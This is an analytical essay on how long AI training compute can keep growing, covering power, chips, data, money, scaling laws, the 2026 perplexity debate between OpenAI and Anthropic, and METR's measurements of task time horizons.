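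Epoch AI expected that by 2030 a single site could get 1 to 5 gigawatts of power, and a network of sites across the United States could get 2 to 45 gigawatts. The network could support training runs of up to 2 × 10³⁰ operations. Of the limits it examined, Epoch AI thought power would constrain growth first and chip manufacturing second. PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* quotes a later projection that the leading system in June 2030 will need 9 gigawatts and cost $200 billion.

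Construction has kept pace so far. The record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and the largest sites are approaching a gigawatt. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argued that bigger sites would take longer to build, citing Meta's Hyperion, which was then due in late 2029 or 2030. As of November 2026, however, Epoch AI expected Hyperion to have more than twice the computing capacity of today's largest site by January 2028. But the trend can't last much longer, because at ten months per doubling, one site would need the entire present output of the American grid by about 2034.

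The grid is the slowest part of the power supply to expand. A transmission line takes about ten years to complete, and new power stations in the United States have recently waited five years for a connection. Gas and solar plants take less than two years to build, and the country added about 25 gigawatts of gas capacity a year in the 2000s. Epoch AI expected electricity to add about 40% to the cost of the chips in 2030, which is not prohibitive. Power therefore limits how fast companies can expand, but it would limit how large they can eventually grow only if nobody built more capacity.

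### Chip factories

In the same 2024 report, Epoch AI expected factories to supply enough chips by 2030 for one developer to train on the equivalent of 100 million H100s. That would allow a training run of 9 × 10²⁹ operations, with a range from 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰. The two bottlenecks were fast memory and the packaging step that joins it to the processor. Manufacturers were expanding capacity for both by 30% to 100% a year.

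The silicon itself was less scarce, since the two million H100s projected for 2024 needed only about 5% of the relevant production capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips. If TSMC devoted all its advanced production to AI, the largest possible training run would grow about tenfold, but the company would make no advanced chips for phones and ordinary computers.

Memory has since become more expensive. Microsoft's finance chief attributed $25 billion of the company's 2026 capital budget to rising prices for memory and other components, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion*. Part of the growth in spending therefore bought no extra computing. Shortages like this slow growth until manufacturers build more factories, which high prices give them a reason to do.

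### Human-written text

Language models learn from human-written text, the supply of which grows slowly. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) estimated that the indexed web holds about 510 trillion tokens, the word fragments that models process, with a range from 130 to 2,100 trillion. Excluding low-quality text and allowing models to train on the rest several times gave an effective stock of roughly 400 trillion. The largest datasets of known size held about 15 trillion tokens, and dataset sizes had been growing 2.4 times a year. On these trends, datasets would become as large as the effective stock between 2026 and 2032, with 2028 as the median, and a training run would then take about 5 × 10²⁸ operations. That is 100 times the compute used to train Grok 4, a level that training compute would also reach in 2028 if it grew fivefold a year.

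Villalobos and colleagues did not expect a shortage of text to stop progress. Training on private messages and social media posts would delay the shortage by about a year and a half, but would seriously compromise privacy. Ten million people typing full-time could add 70 trillion words a year, for hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that images, audio and video might triple the supply of data. Training methods also improve every year, partly by extracting more from the same text.

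The most important reply is synthetic data, which AI models generate themselves. A model produces many attempts at a problem, a checking procedure keeps the good ones, and the next model trains on them. This works because checking an answer is often easier than finding it. For example, a computer can check a program by running tests on it. The game-playing system AlphaZero surpassed human experts by training only on games against itself.

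Epoch AI roughly estimated how much computing it would take to generate training data with AI models. If a model reasons step by step, each answer takes about ten times more computing but is about as good as one from a model with ten times the training compute. Developers can then use those answers to train a model ten times larger. Generating the answers would take about as much computing as the training itself, doubling the total. At recent growth rates, that would delay the larger model by about five months.

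Training on synthetic data has two main risks. Models that train repeatedly on their own output can lose the variety of human writing, and an imperfect checker lets errors through. In 2024 the evidence that synthetic data works was good for mathematics and programming and mixed elsewhere. Since then the leading companies have built "reasoning" models, which learn largely by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, so synthetic data is now normal in those fields. A shortage of text would matter most for skills that are hard to check.

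### How long a training run can last

Longer training runs supplied about a third of past growth, and this source will soon run out. A developer who starts earlier has more time but has to make do with older chips and methods. Suppose training methods improve threefold a year and chip performance per dollar 1.35-fold, so that together they improve 4.05-fold. For a run of L years that must finish on a fixed date, the result is then proportional to

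L × 4.05^(−L)

This is greatest when L = 1/ln 4.05, which is 0.71 years or 8.6 months. Training runs have been getting 1.4 times longer each year, and Epoch AI expects them to reach this length around May 2027, with a range from August 2025 to September 2029. Once runs stop getting longer, fivefold annual growth falls to about 3.6-fold unless companies buy chips faster. If AI speeds up research, the best length gets shorter, and would be less than five months if methods improved tenfold a year.

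Delays inside the computer set another limit. Each training batch has to pass through every layer of the model and back before the next can start. Larger models have more layers, and signals take time to travel between chips. Epoch AI estimated that these delays would cap a single run at between 3 × 10³⁰ and 10³² operations on 2024 hardware. If training compute grew fivefold a year, runs would reach that range between late 2030 and early 2033. Faster networks or larger batches would raise the cap.

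### Money

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent just over $200 billion on capital projects in 2024 (Goldman, 2026, *Big tech hyperscalers will spend $700 billion on AI infrastructure this year*). Tom's Hardware puts their 2025 total at $410 billion. The 2026 plans listed in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) add up to as much as $740 billion. Not all of this spending is for AI, but AI is the reason for the increase.

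Growth from $410 billion to $740 billion is a factor of 1.8, and the table continues that growth for five years. Epoch AI describes $1 trillion as almost 1% of world output, which implies that world output is about $110 trillion. The table assumes that output grows 5% a year, including inflation.

| Year | Spending at 1.8× a year ($ trillion) | Share of world output |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 0.74 | 0.7% |
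| 2027 | 1.3 | 1.2% |
| 2028 | 2.4 | 2.0% |
| 2029 | 4.3 | 3.4% |
| 2030 | 7.8 | 5.8% |
| 2031 | 14.0 | 10% |

About a quarter of the world's output goes into investment, including houses, roads and factories. If the spending trend continued, four companies would account for two-fifths of this investment by 2031 and would spend more than the world's entire output by 2036. The trend must therefore break within about ten years, and probably within five.

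This spending already shows signs of strain. In the third quarter of 2026, all of the four companies except Microsoft spent more on capital projects than their operations brought in. On 30 October, worries about this spending and a poor forecast from Intel contributed to a one-day fall of more than $1 trillion in the value of the Nasdaq 100 companies. Several banks expect AI-related capital spending to reach $1 trillion in 2027, less than the table's figure for the four companies alone. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which argues that growth can continue until 2030, lists a change in investor sentiment as one of the most likely reasons it might not.

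Anthropic's annualised revenue, however, rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Its spending on computing has been growing fourfold a year, and Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts it at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter. An August 2026 Epoch AI case study of the company concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

AI could also raise the limit by raising economic output. The computing the world can buy in a year is the share of output it spends on computing, multiplied by output and by performance per dollar. Once the share stops rising, only the other two can grow. If output grew 3% a year and performance per dollar 49%, the amount of computing bought would grow by a factor of 1.53 a year. If AI tripled economic growth to 9%, that factor would rise only to 1.62. To sustain fivefold annual growth in computing at a constant share, world output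 would have to more than triple every year.

A modest productivity boom would therefore not be enough to sustain the trend. AI would have to raise output, output pay for more computing, and computing improve AI, in a feedback loop like the one in von Foerster's population model. Epoch AI similarly concludes that once the leading companies use most of the world's AI chips, continued fourfold growth would require capital spending to more than double every year, which is feasible only if AI dramatically accelerates the economy. Extending the training-compute trend far into the 2030s assumes such a transformation, so the extended trend can't be used as evidence that one is coming.

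### Slower growth or a ceiling

Most of these limits are limits on speed. The dates below assume that recent trends continue until they meet each one.

| Limit | Approximate date | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a training run | 2027 | Slower growth |
| Human-written text | 2028 | Extra cost, and slower growth where checking is hard |
| Electric power and chip factories | 2030 | Growth at the pace of construction |
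| Money | 2030, at about 6% of world output | Growth at the pace of chip prices and the economy |
| Delays between chips | 2030–2033 | Ceiling on a single run with 2024 equipment |
| Energy per operation in CMOS | 2043, give or take six years | Ceiling on operations per joule |
| Landauer's limit | 2042–2119 | Ceiling for all chips that erase information |

The firmest limits are thus at least a decade away, and they apply to efficiency rather than to the total amount of computing. The money limit comes much sooner, but on a logarithmic chart it bends a steep line into a shallower one rather than flattening it like the top of a logistic curve. Growth of five times a year from mid-2025 to the end of 2029 would multiply training compute by about 1,400. Growth of 1.5 times a year would then take 13 years, until about 2043, to multiply it by another 200. That would be a severe slowdown, but compute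 would still grow slightly faster than the Moore's law pace of doubling every two years.

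## How much ability more computing buys

The value of growth in computing depends on how much each increase improves AI. In the fields where people have measured this, exponential growth in computing has usually produced close to linear growth in performance.

### Chess, Go, weather, proteins and oil

Thompson and colleagues (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, compared performance with the computing power used in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration. In chess, for example, they measured performance by the programs' ratings. Computing power explained between 49% and 94% of the improvement in these fields. Since 1990, the computing power used had grown 38% a year in the slowest-growing field and 145% a year in the fastest, or 25-fold and 7,800-fold per decade.

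Performance followed a logarithm:

performance = a + b × log(computing power)

The constants a and b differ between fields. Economists usually assume a power law, under which each doubling of computing raises performance by a fixed percentage. Under a logarithm, each doubling adds a fixed amount, which is a smaller and smaller percentage of current performance.

Chess shows where the logarithm comes from. A chess program looks ahead by trying out moves and replies. A typical position has about 35 legal moves, and even an efficient search has to examine about six times as many positions to see one half-move (one player's turn) further. In the early 1980s the designers of the chess machine Belle played versions of it against each other at different search depths, and each extra half-move added about 200 rating points. Tenfold more computing therefore added about 250 points. Similarly, halving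 the spacing of a weather model's three-dimensional grid takes 16 times the computing, because the grid has eight times as many points and the time steps must be half as long.

Whether these returns look poor depends partly on the scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic. A player rated 250 points above an opponent can expect to score about 81% of the points, and every further 250 points multiplies the odds by about four. The same results therefore show diminishing returns in rating points but steady returns in odds of winning. Neither scale is the correct one, and the same problem arises with language models.

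The philosopher David Thorstad cites this study as evidence that exponential growth in computing does not bring exponential growth in intelligence. The study supports this for the measures it used, but it relies on historical records, in which algorithms and data improved alongside computing. Thompson and colleagues count the changes in algorithms needed to use more computing as part of computing's contribution. Some advances don't fit the pattern. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 made a large improvement in predicting the shapes of proteins, mainly through a better method. For many proteins it was about as accurate as laboratory methods, after a few weeks of training on the equivalent of 100 to 200 graphics chips.

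### Scaling laws

Researchers can run a cleaner experiment with language models. They train a series of models that differ only in size, data and training compute, then measure each one's loss, which is its average error in predicting the next token of text it was not trained on. A scaling law is a formula fitted to the results.

In 2020 a team at OpenAI led by the physicist Jared Kaplan found that loss falls as a power of training compute:

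loss ∝ compute^(−0.05)

With an exponent of −0.05, ten times the compute cuts the loss by 11%, since 10^(−0.05) is about 0.89. Halving the loss takes 2^20, or about a million, times as much compute. If compute grows fivefold a year, that increase would take almost nine years.

In 2022 DeepMind trained more than 400 models and fitted a formula with a floor:

loss = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and D is the number of training tokens. Developers learned that they had been making models too large and training them on too little text. DeepMind's Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, outperformed a model four times its size that had used about the same compute.

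By this formula, Chinchilla's loss was about 1.94, of which 1.69 was the floor, so even an infinitely large model with infinite data would have a loss only 13% lower. The part above the floor shrinks faster than the 2020 exponent suggests. If developers divide compute well between size and data, it falls as compute^(−0.15), and halving it takes about 90 times more compute. The famous factor of a million for halving the total loss is based on the assumption that a model could eliminate all of its error.

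Loss must therefore plateau, but its floor has no obvious connection to the limits of intelligence. The floor reflects the part of text that nobody could predict, such as which name a novelist picks for a character. Even language models that are much worse than people at almost everything else predict the next token far better than people do, so nobody can say what loss corresponds to human-level intelligence, let alone superintelligence.

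### Poor returns or a poor measure

The philosopher Toby Ord interprets the scaling laws as showing extremely poor returns. In his view, AI improved quickly because companies put exponentially more resources into training, even though each increase improved it only a little. If so, progress depends on growing budgets, and that growth must eventually stop.

The usual reply is that small falls in loss have come with large gains in ability. This can happen because most tokens are easy, so a large improvement on the few hard ones barely changes the average loss. Suppose one token in a thousand is the answer to a hard problem, and a model improves from giving the right answer a probability of 1% to giving it 90%. The loss on that token falls from 4.6 to 0.1, but the average over all tokens falls by only 0.0045, which is half a percent for a model with a loss of 0.9.

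Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) tested the link between loss and ability in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. Models of different sizes with the same loss performed about equally well on other tasks. On some tasks, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a threshold, and then improved. Loss therefore helps predict ability, but a formula for loss doesn't predict where the thresholds lie.

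Sceptics can also use this reply. If a small fall in loss can bring a large new ability, then the abilities still missing may depend on a last small reduction in loss that takes a very large amount of computing to achieve. The scaling laws can't show whether this is true, because they describe the average error and not which tokens the model gets right.

### Better data and methods

A scaling law holds the training method fixed, but methods improve. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured how much. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a publicly known recipe for building a model and a public collection of text, trained models with different combinations of the two, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data let a model reach the same score with a twelfth of the compute, and better recipes let it do so with a bit over a quarter.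 If the two gains multiply, the compute needed for a given score fell by a factor of 44 in six years, or 1.9 a year.

These models used at most 10¹⁹ operations, about 50 million times fewer than Grok 4. Some methods help more at large scale, so the experiment may understate progress at the leading companies. It may also overstate the share of progress due to data, if newer text collections contain more of the material the benchmarks test.

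Recent models suggest that the gains are also large at full scale. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, wrote in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ operations each to train, and many took far less. These included models that advanced the state of the art, according to the Chinese outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Grok 4 had used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations in mid-2025. McCandlish's figure covers single training runs, not the experiments behind them, but it shows that the best model need not be the one trained with the most compute.

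Better methods would reduce the slowdown that follows when spending on computing levels off. If ability rises by an equal step for every tenfold increase in compute, the yearly gain is proportional to the logarithm of compute's yearly growth factor. When that factor falls from 5 to 1.5, gains slow to a quarter of their former pace (log 1.5 / log 5). If better methods also multiply the effect of compute by three every year, the combined factor falls from 15 to 4.5, and gains slow only to 56% of their former pace. This assumes that methods keep improving at the same rate, which may not hold because researchers find better methods by running experiments that also need computing.

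### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

Since 2024, much of the improvement has come from reinforcement learning, a form of trial-and-error training done after pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. The resulting reasoning models write out many intermediate steps before answering, so each answer takes more computing.

The returns again look logarithmic. When OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it published charts of the model's accuracy on a school mathematics contest. Accuracy rose in a roughly straight line as the computing used for either reinforcement learning or each answer grew exponentially. The simplest way to use more computing on an answer is to try repeatedly and check the results. Extra computing does very little for problems far out of a model's reach, though it helps a great deal with those the model can nearly solve. If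 each attempt succeeds 1% of the time, 100 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success and 460 attempts give 99%. If each attempt succeeds one time in a million, it takes 4.6 million attempts to reach 99%.

Progress sped up around the time reasoning models appeared. The best score on Epoch AI's capability index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single estimated score, rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. Epoch AI found no such speed-up on WeirdML, a test in which models write machine-learning programs for unusual problems.

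In early 2026 some forecasters argued that this boost would fade, and they expected progress to return to its earlier pace that year or the next. Reinforcement learning had started as a tiny part of training. If it uses 1% of a training run's compute, a company can increase it a hundredfold and only double the total. After that, it can grow no faster than the whole budget. Ord made a related argument about longer reasoning, which can't keep growing if every answer costs more than the last. Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* disputes this. A reader of the post suggested checking whether the cost of running models doubles faster than the length of the tasks they can complete.

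The predicted slowdown had not appeared by December 2026. In a late-2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist suggests that the rate of progress about doubled once at OpenAI, in 2024, and once at Anthropic, in late 2025, when Anthropic's own large-scale reinforcement learning may have begun to produce results. Progress at both companies was roughly linear before and after the change. On this reading, reinforcement learning produced a lasting increase in the rate of progress, whereas the forecasters had expected a one-off gain. But pretraining also began to improve quickly in 2026, which may have offset a decline in the gains from reinforcement learning.

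### Perplexity as a yardstick

Evidence about pretraining at the leading companies was scarce until 22 November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's loss figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). The figures use log-perplexity, another name for loss. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate", in which a model assigns some probability to "chocolate" given the first three words. Log-perplexity is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct token, averaged over many tokens. A value of 0.99 means that the model typically gives the correct token a probability of 37%.

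OpenAI measured its models on private code that it had kept out of training. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. These scores correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47%. On this measure, a chatbot that often failed at school arithmetic and a model that solves open problems are only ten percentage points apart, which is the best support so far for the reply to Ord. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70, where the typical probability is about 50%.

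The loss figures also contain a near-plateau. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that they differ little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which was released almost three years later. Over the same period, OpenAI's score on Epoch AI's index rose from 126 to 152. Progress had moved to reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, so someone who had seen only the loss figures in late 2025 could reasonably have concluded that it had almost stopped.

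Pretraining progress then sped up. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), a post for the AI evaluation organisation METR, fitted two straight lines to the figures. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) offers a mundane explanation, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research at once. Ord suspects that the curve's shape is a measurement artefact, since newer models train on more code and OpenAI tests them on code. Raschka wants to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis. Until OpenAI publishes one, the data show that loss fell faster over time, but not how much of the fall came from more computing.

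Pachocki published the figures to support a proposal that developers agree on limits based on perplexity and other measures, and not pass them until they understand and can monitor what their models do (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Eight days later, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, backed the idea. They called perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ" but did not say where the first limit should be (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

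Anthropic replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published the company's own loss curve. Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool but objects to using it as a limit because it ignores reinforcement learning. The table shows OpenAI's losses and scores on Anthropic's internal capability index, both from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), alongside scores from Epoch AI's index.

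| Model | Log-perplexity | Anthropic's index | Epoch AI's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 predict text almost equally well, but o3 scores about 20 points higher on both indices. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores at least 10 points lower. Three versions of Claude Sonnet, 3.5 to 3.7, also predict text almost equally well but scored 130, 133 and 140.

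Kaplan also objects that companies could manipulate the measure. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity but could be arbitrarily capable. Companies under a limit might put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) notes that each company measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of the curves but not their heights.

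Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue if loss reached a limit. He took 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and predicted each one's score on Epoch AI's index from its loss and release date. At a fixed loss, scores rose 6.9 points a year. The best scores among such models rose 13.3 points a year, so about half the progress (52%, range 35% to 75%) came from something other than better prediction of text. The result hardly changed when he measured loss on web pages instead of code, which weakens Ord's objection to OpenAI's chart. The estimate might not apply to the leading companies, and it certainly wouldn't apply if a limit had forced every company to find other ways to improve.

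OpenAI's loss began to fall seven times faster in 2026, but capability indices kept to their earlier trends. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. Alternatively, the gains from reinforcement learning may have shrunk just as those from pretraining grew, as the early-2026 forecasters would have expected. The scale of an index is also a modelling choice, so capability may not rise steadily even when the index does.

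### Limits set by the problem

The limits discussed so far come from the machine or its training. Some problems also have limits that would hold for any solver, however intelligent.

No player can do better than perfect play. An adult can play noughts and crosses perfectly, so a superintelligence could only draw against them. In 2007 a team led by Jonathan Schaeffer proved that draughts on the 8×8 board is also a draw if neither side makes a mistake. Chess, with more than 10⁴⁴ legal positions, is too large to solve like this, but the best programs already draw almost every game against each other from the normal starting position. Extra computing now makes very little difference in chess. But this plateau is far above human level. The programs have ratings of around 3,600 on their own lists, while the highest rating any human has reached is 2,882. The two scales aren't exactly comparable,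 but a gap of 700 points would mean that the program scores about 98% against the human.

Weather prediction has a limit that more intelligence probably can't remove. Small errors in measuring the atmosphere grow until they spoil the forecast. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that finer measurements would help less and less, because small eddies change faster than large weather systems. On the standard theory of turbulence, each halving of the smallest measured distance adds only about 63% as much forecasting time as the halving before. If the first adds a day, the second adds 15 hours, the third adds nine and a half, and infinitely many halvings would add less than three days in total. Meteorologists usually put the limit for day-to-day weather at about two weeks. AI forecasts need much less computing, and in 2023 Google DeepMind's GraphCast produced a ten-day forecast in under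 a minute, but this does not move the limit. Beyond that limit, a superintelligence would have to work with probabilities, as human forecasters do.

Computational hardness is less of an obstacle than it sounds. If the only way to solve a problem is to try every combination of n yes-or-no choices, it takes 2ⁿ steps, so even a superintelligence with a thousand times more computing could handle only ten more choices. But most hardness results concern exact answers in the worst case, which people rarely need. A delivery company can find a route very close to the shortest one without checking every route. Computer scientists have also proved few firm lower limits on the number of steps a problem takes, so better algorithms may exist for many hard problems. Nobody will find a random 256-bit encryption key by trying all the possibilities, but a good enough mathematician might find a flaw in the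 cipher.

Waiting for physical experiments is likely to limit progress more. Cells take time to divide, and a trial that measures five-year survival takes five years. If waiting for experiments takes 30% of a research project's time and thinking takes the rest, infinitely fast thinking would make the project only 3.3 times faster. A superintelligence could choose better experiments, run more of them at once and replace some with calculation. AlphaFold 2 can replace some of the experiments used to determine protein structures, but it learned from about 170,000 structures that laboratories had determined over decades.

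This limit applies more to what a superintelligence could do in the world than to whether anyone could build one. AI research needs experiments too, but nearly all of them run on computers, so their speed depends on the supply of chips. Mathematics needs no laboratory. Progress in AI research and mathematics could therefore be very fast, while medicine, where researchers have to wait to see how patients respond, might advance only a few times faster than it does now.

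## Measurements of the length of task that AI can complete

A model's loss is hard to translate into work that people are paid to do. Since 2025 METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has measured AI in terms of such work, using the length of the tasks it can complete. METR's chart is probably the best-known evidence that AI ability is growing exponentially. A model's time horizon is the time a human expert needs for tasks that the model completes with a given probability, usually 50%.

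Task length has no upper limit, so measuring it can reveal exponential growth, which most earlier measures could not have done. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026), which proposes a logistic curve for METR's data, points out that a score such as the percentage of correct answers has a maximum.

### How METR measures a time horizon

For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The tasks take a person from about a second to about 30 hours.

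| Task | Time for a human expert |
|---|---|
| Pick out the shell script from four file names | 3 seconds |
| Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia | 1 minute |
| Find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation | 9 minutes |
| Write a program that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from examples | 56 minutes |
| Make a program for testing trading strategies 30 times faster with custom code for graphics chips | 8 hours |

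METR hired skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they could. They made more than 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. METR's researchers estimated the length of the 21 tasks for which they had no human times.

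Each AI model then tried each task about eight times, with tools that let it run programs and read the results. Every attempt counted as a success or a failure. Where a task had a continuous score, the pass mark was roughly what a person achieved. For each model, Kwa and colleagues then fitted a logistic regression of success on the logarithm of human time:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

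Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's 50% time horizon (the value of t at which its probability of success is one half), and β sets how sharply that probability falls as tasks get longer. Logistic growth follows the same S-shaped function, but here the function describes how one model's success rate changes with task length, and it does not imply a ceiling on progress.

For example, METR put the 50% horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon at 25 minutes, as tdo (2025) reported in *tdko's Shortform*. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, so (137/25)^β = 4, and β is about 0.81. The formula gives GPT-5 a 94% chance of success on a five-minute task, 66% on a one-hour task and 26% on an eight-hour task. Each doubling of the task's length cuts the odds of success by 43%.

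The same curve would put GPT-5's 99% horizon at about half a minute. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because measuring them accurately would take many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. Still, the calculation roughly shows how much the headline number depends on using a 50% success threshold.

An AI with a given 50% horizon may consistently succeed at some tasks of that length and consistently fail at others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long an AI can work unattended, and AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A thousand one-hour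 mathematics problems do not count as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one.

### From two seconds to a working week

Time horizons rose from two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for o3, released in April 2025. Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date and found that the horizon had doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizons were four to six times shorter but doubled at nearly the same rate, every 204 days. Because o3 lay well above the line, Kwa and colleagues suspected that growth had sped up since 2024.

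In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* expanded the suite to 228 tasks and re-estimated 14 models. The doubling time since 2019 was again about seven months, but for models released since 2023 it was 131 days, a little over four months. The old suite had given 165 days for those years, so part of the apparent speed-up came from the choice of tasks. The new suite lowered the estimated horizon of the original GPT-4 by 35% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, to 3.6 hours.

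The next table gives 50% horizons on the larger suite. The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), and the others come from the January revision. In March METR corrected a statistical mistake that had inflated recent models' horizons by up to 20%, so the last row is not strictly comparable with the ones above it.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
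|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1.0 hours | 0.5–1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.0 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2.0–8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |

The top of METR's confidence interval is about three times the bottom for o3 and more than twelve times for Opus 4.6. METR estimates a model's horizon as the task length at which its success rate falls to one half. If a model succeeds at most of the longest tasks, METR has very little data for estimating that length. The suite had no task longer than 30 hours, and METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that took eight hours or more. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May 2026, it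 warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

The models became too capable for the test sooner than people close to it expected. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, guessed that the longest horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40 hours. By early March, Cotra thought this forecast was much too low.

METR published a new suite of tasks on 20 November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public models on abilities relevant to AI research, adding tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can complete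 has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months. That is about tenfold growth a year, compared with 3.3-fold at the original rate.

If the length of task that models can complete doubles every 3.6 months, it will grow from a 40-hour week to a 167-hour working month by about the middle of 2027. The 2025 paper had projected that this would happen between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Growth has so far sped up, with no sign of a plateau. The weakness of this evidence is that most of the human times in the new suite are estimates, because paying several experts to spend weeks on the same task is expensive and some of them will fail.

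### How much the analysis can change

In a March 2026 note, METR tested how much the horizons depend on statistical choices. It concentrated on Opus 4.6, which was nearest the limit of the task suite and therefore the most sensitive to those choices. If the data are altered so that Opus 4.6 succeeds at every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon falls from 12 hours to 9, even though its performance has improved. This happens because the formula treats failure on a very easy task as almost impossible, so a few such failures make the whole fitted curve shallower, and a shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. Removing the easy failures steepens the curve and almost doubles the 80% horizon, to more than two hours.

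Replacing the logistic curve with reasonable alternatives lowers recent 50% horizons by up to 35% and raises 80% horizons by up to 100%. Leaving out the publicly available tasks cuts Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because this removes a handful of machine-learning tasks on which the model did far better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them. METR thinks the result mainly shows how much a few tasks can affect a horizon estimate.

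Estimates of how long the tasks take humans are also noisy. METR estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' guesses within a factor of four. The tasks that look longest are therefore likely to be overestimates. Correcting for this might lower the best models' time horizons by 30%, though METR thought anything from no change to a 60% reduction was possible.

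*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examines whether METR's estimates of human completion times are too short. METR averages only successful attempts, and in the original study people succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts at the longer tasks. An attempt abandoned after five hours is still evidence that the task is long. Counting the failures raises models' horizons by 28% to 47%, about as much as METR's possible correction would lower them, so it isn't clear whether the published horizons are too long or too short. If the human times were off by as much as one expert typically differs from another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

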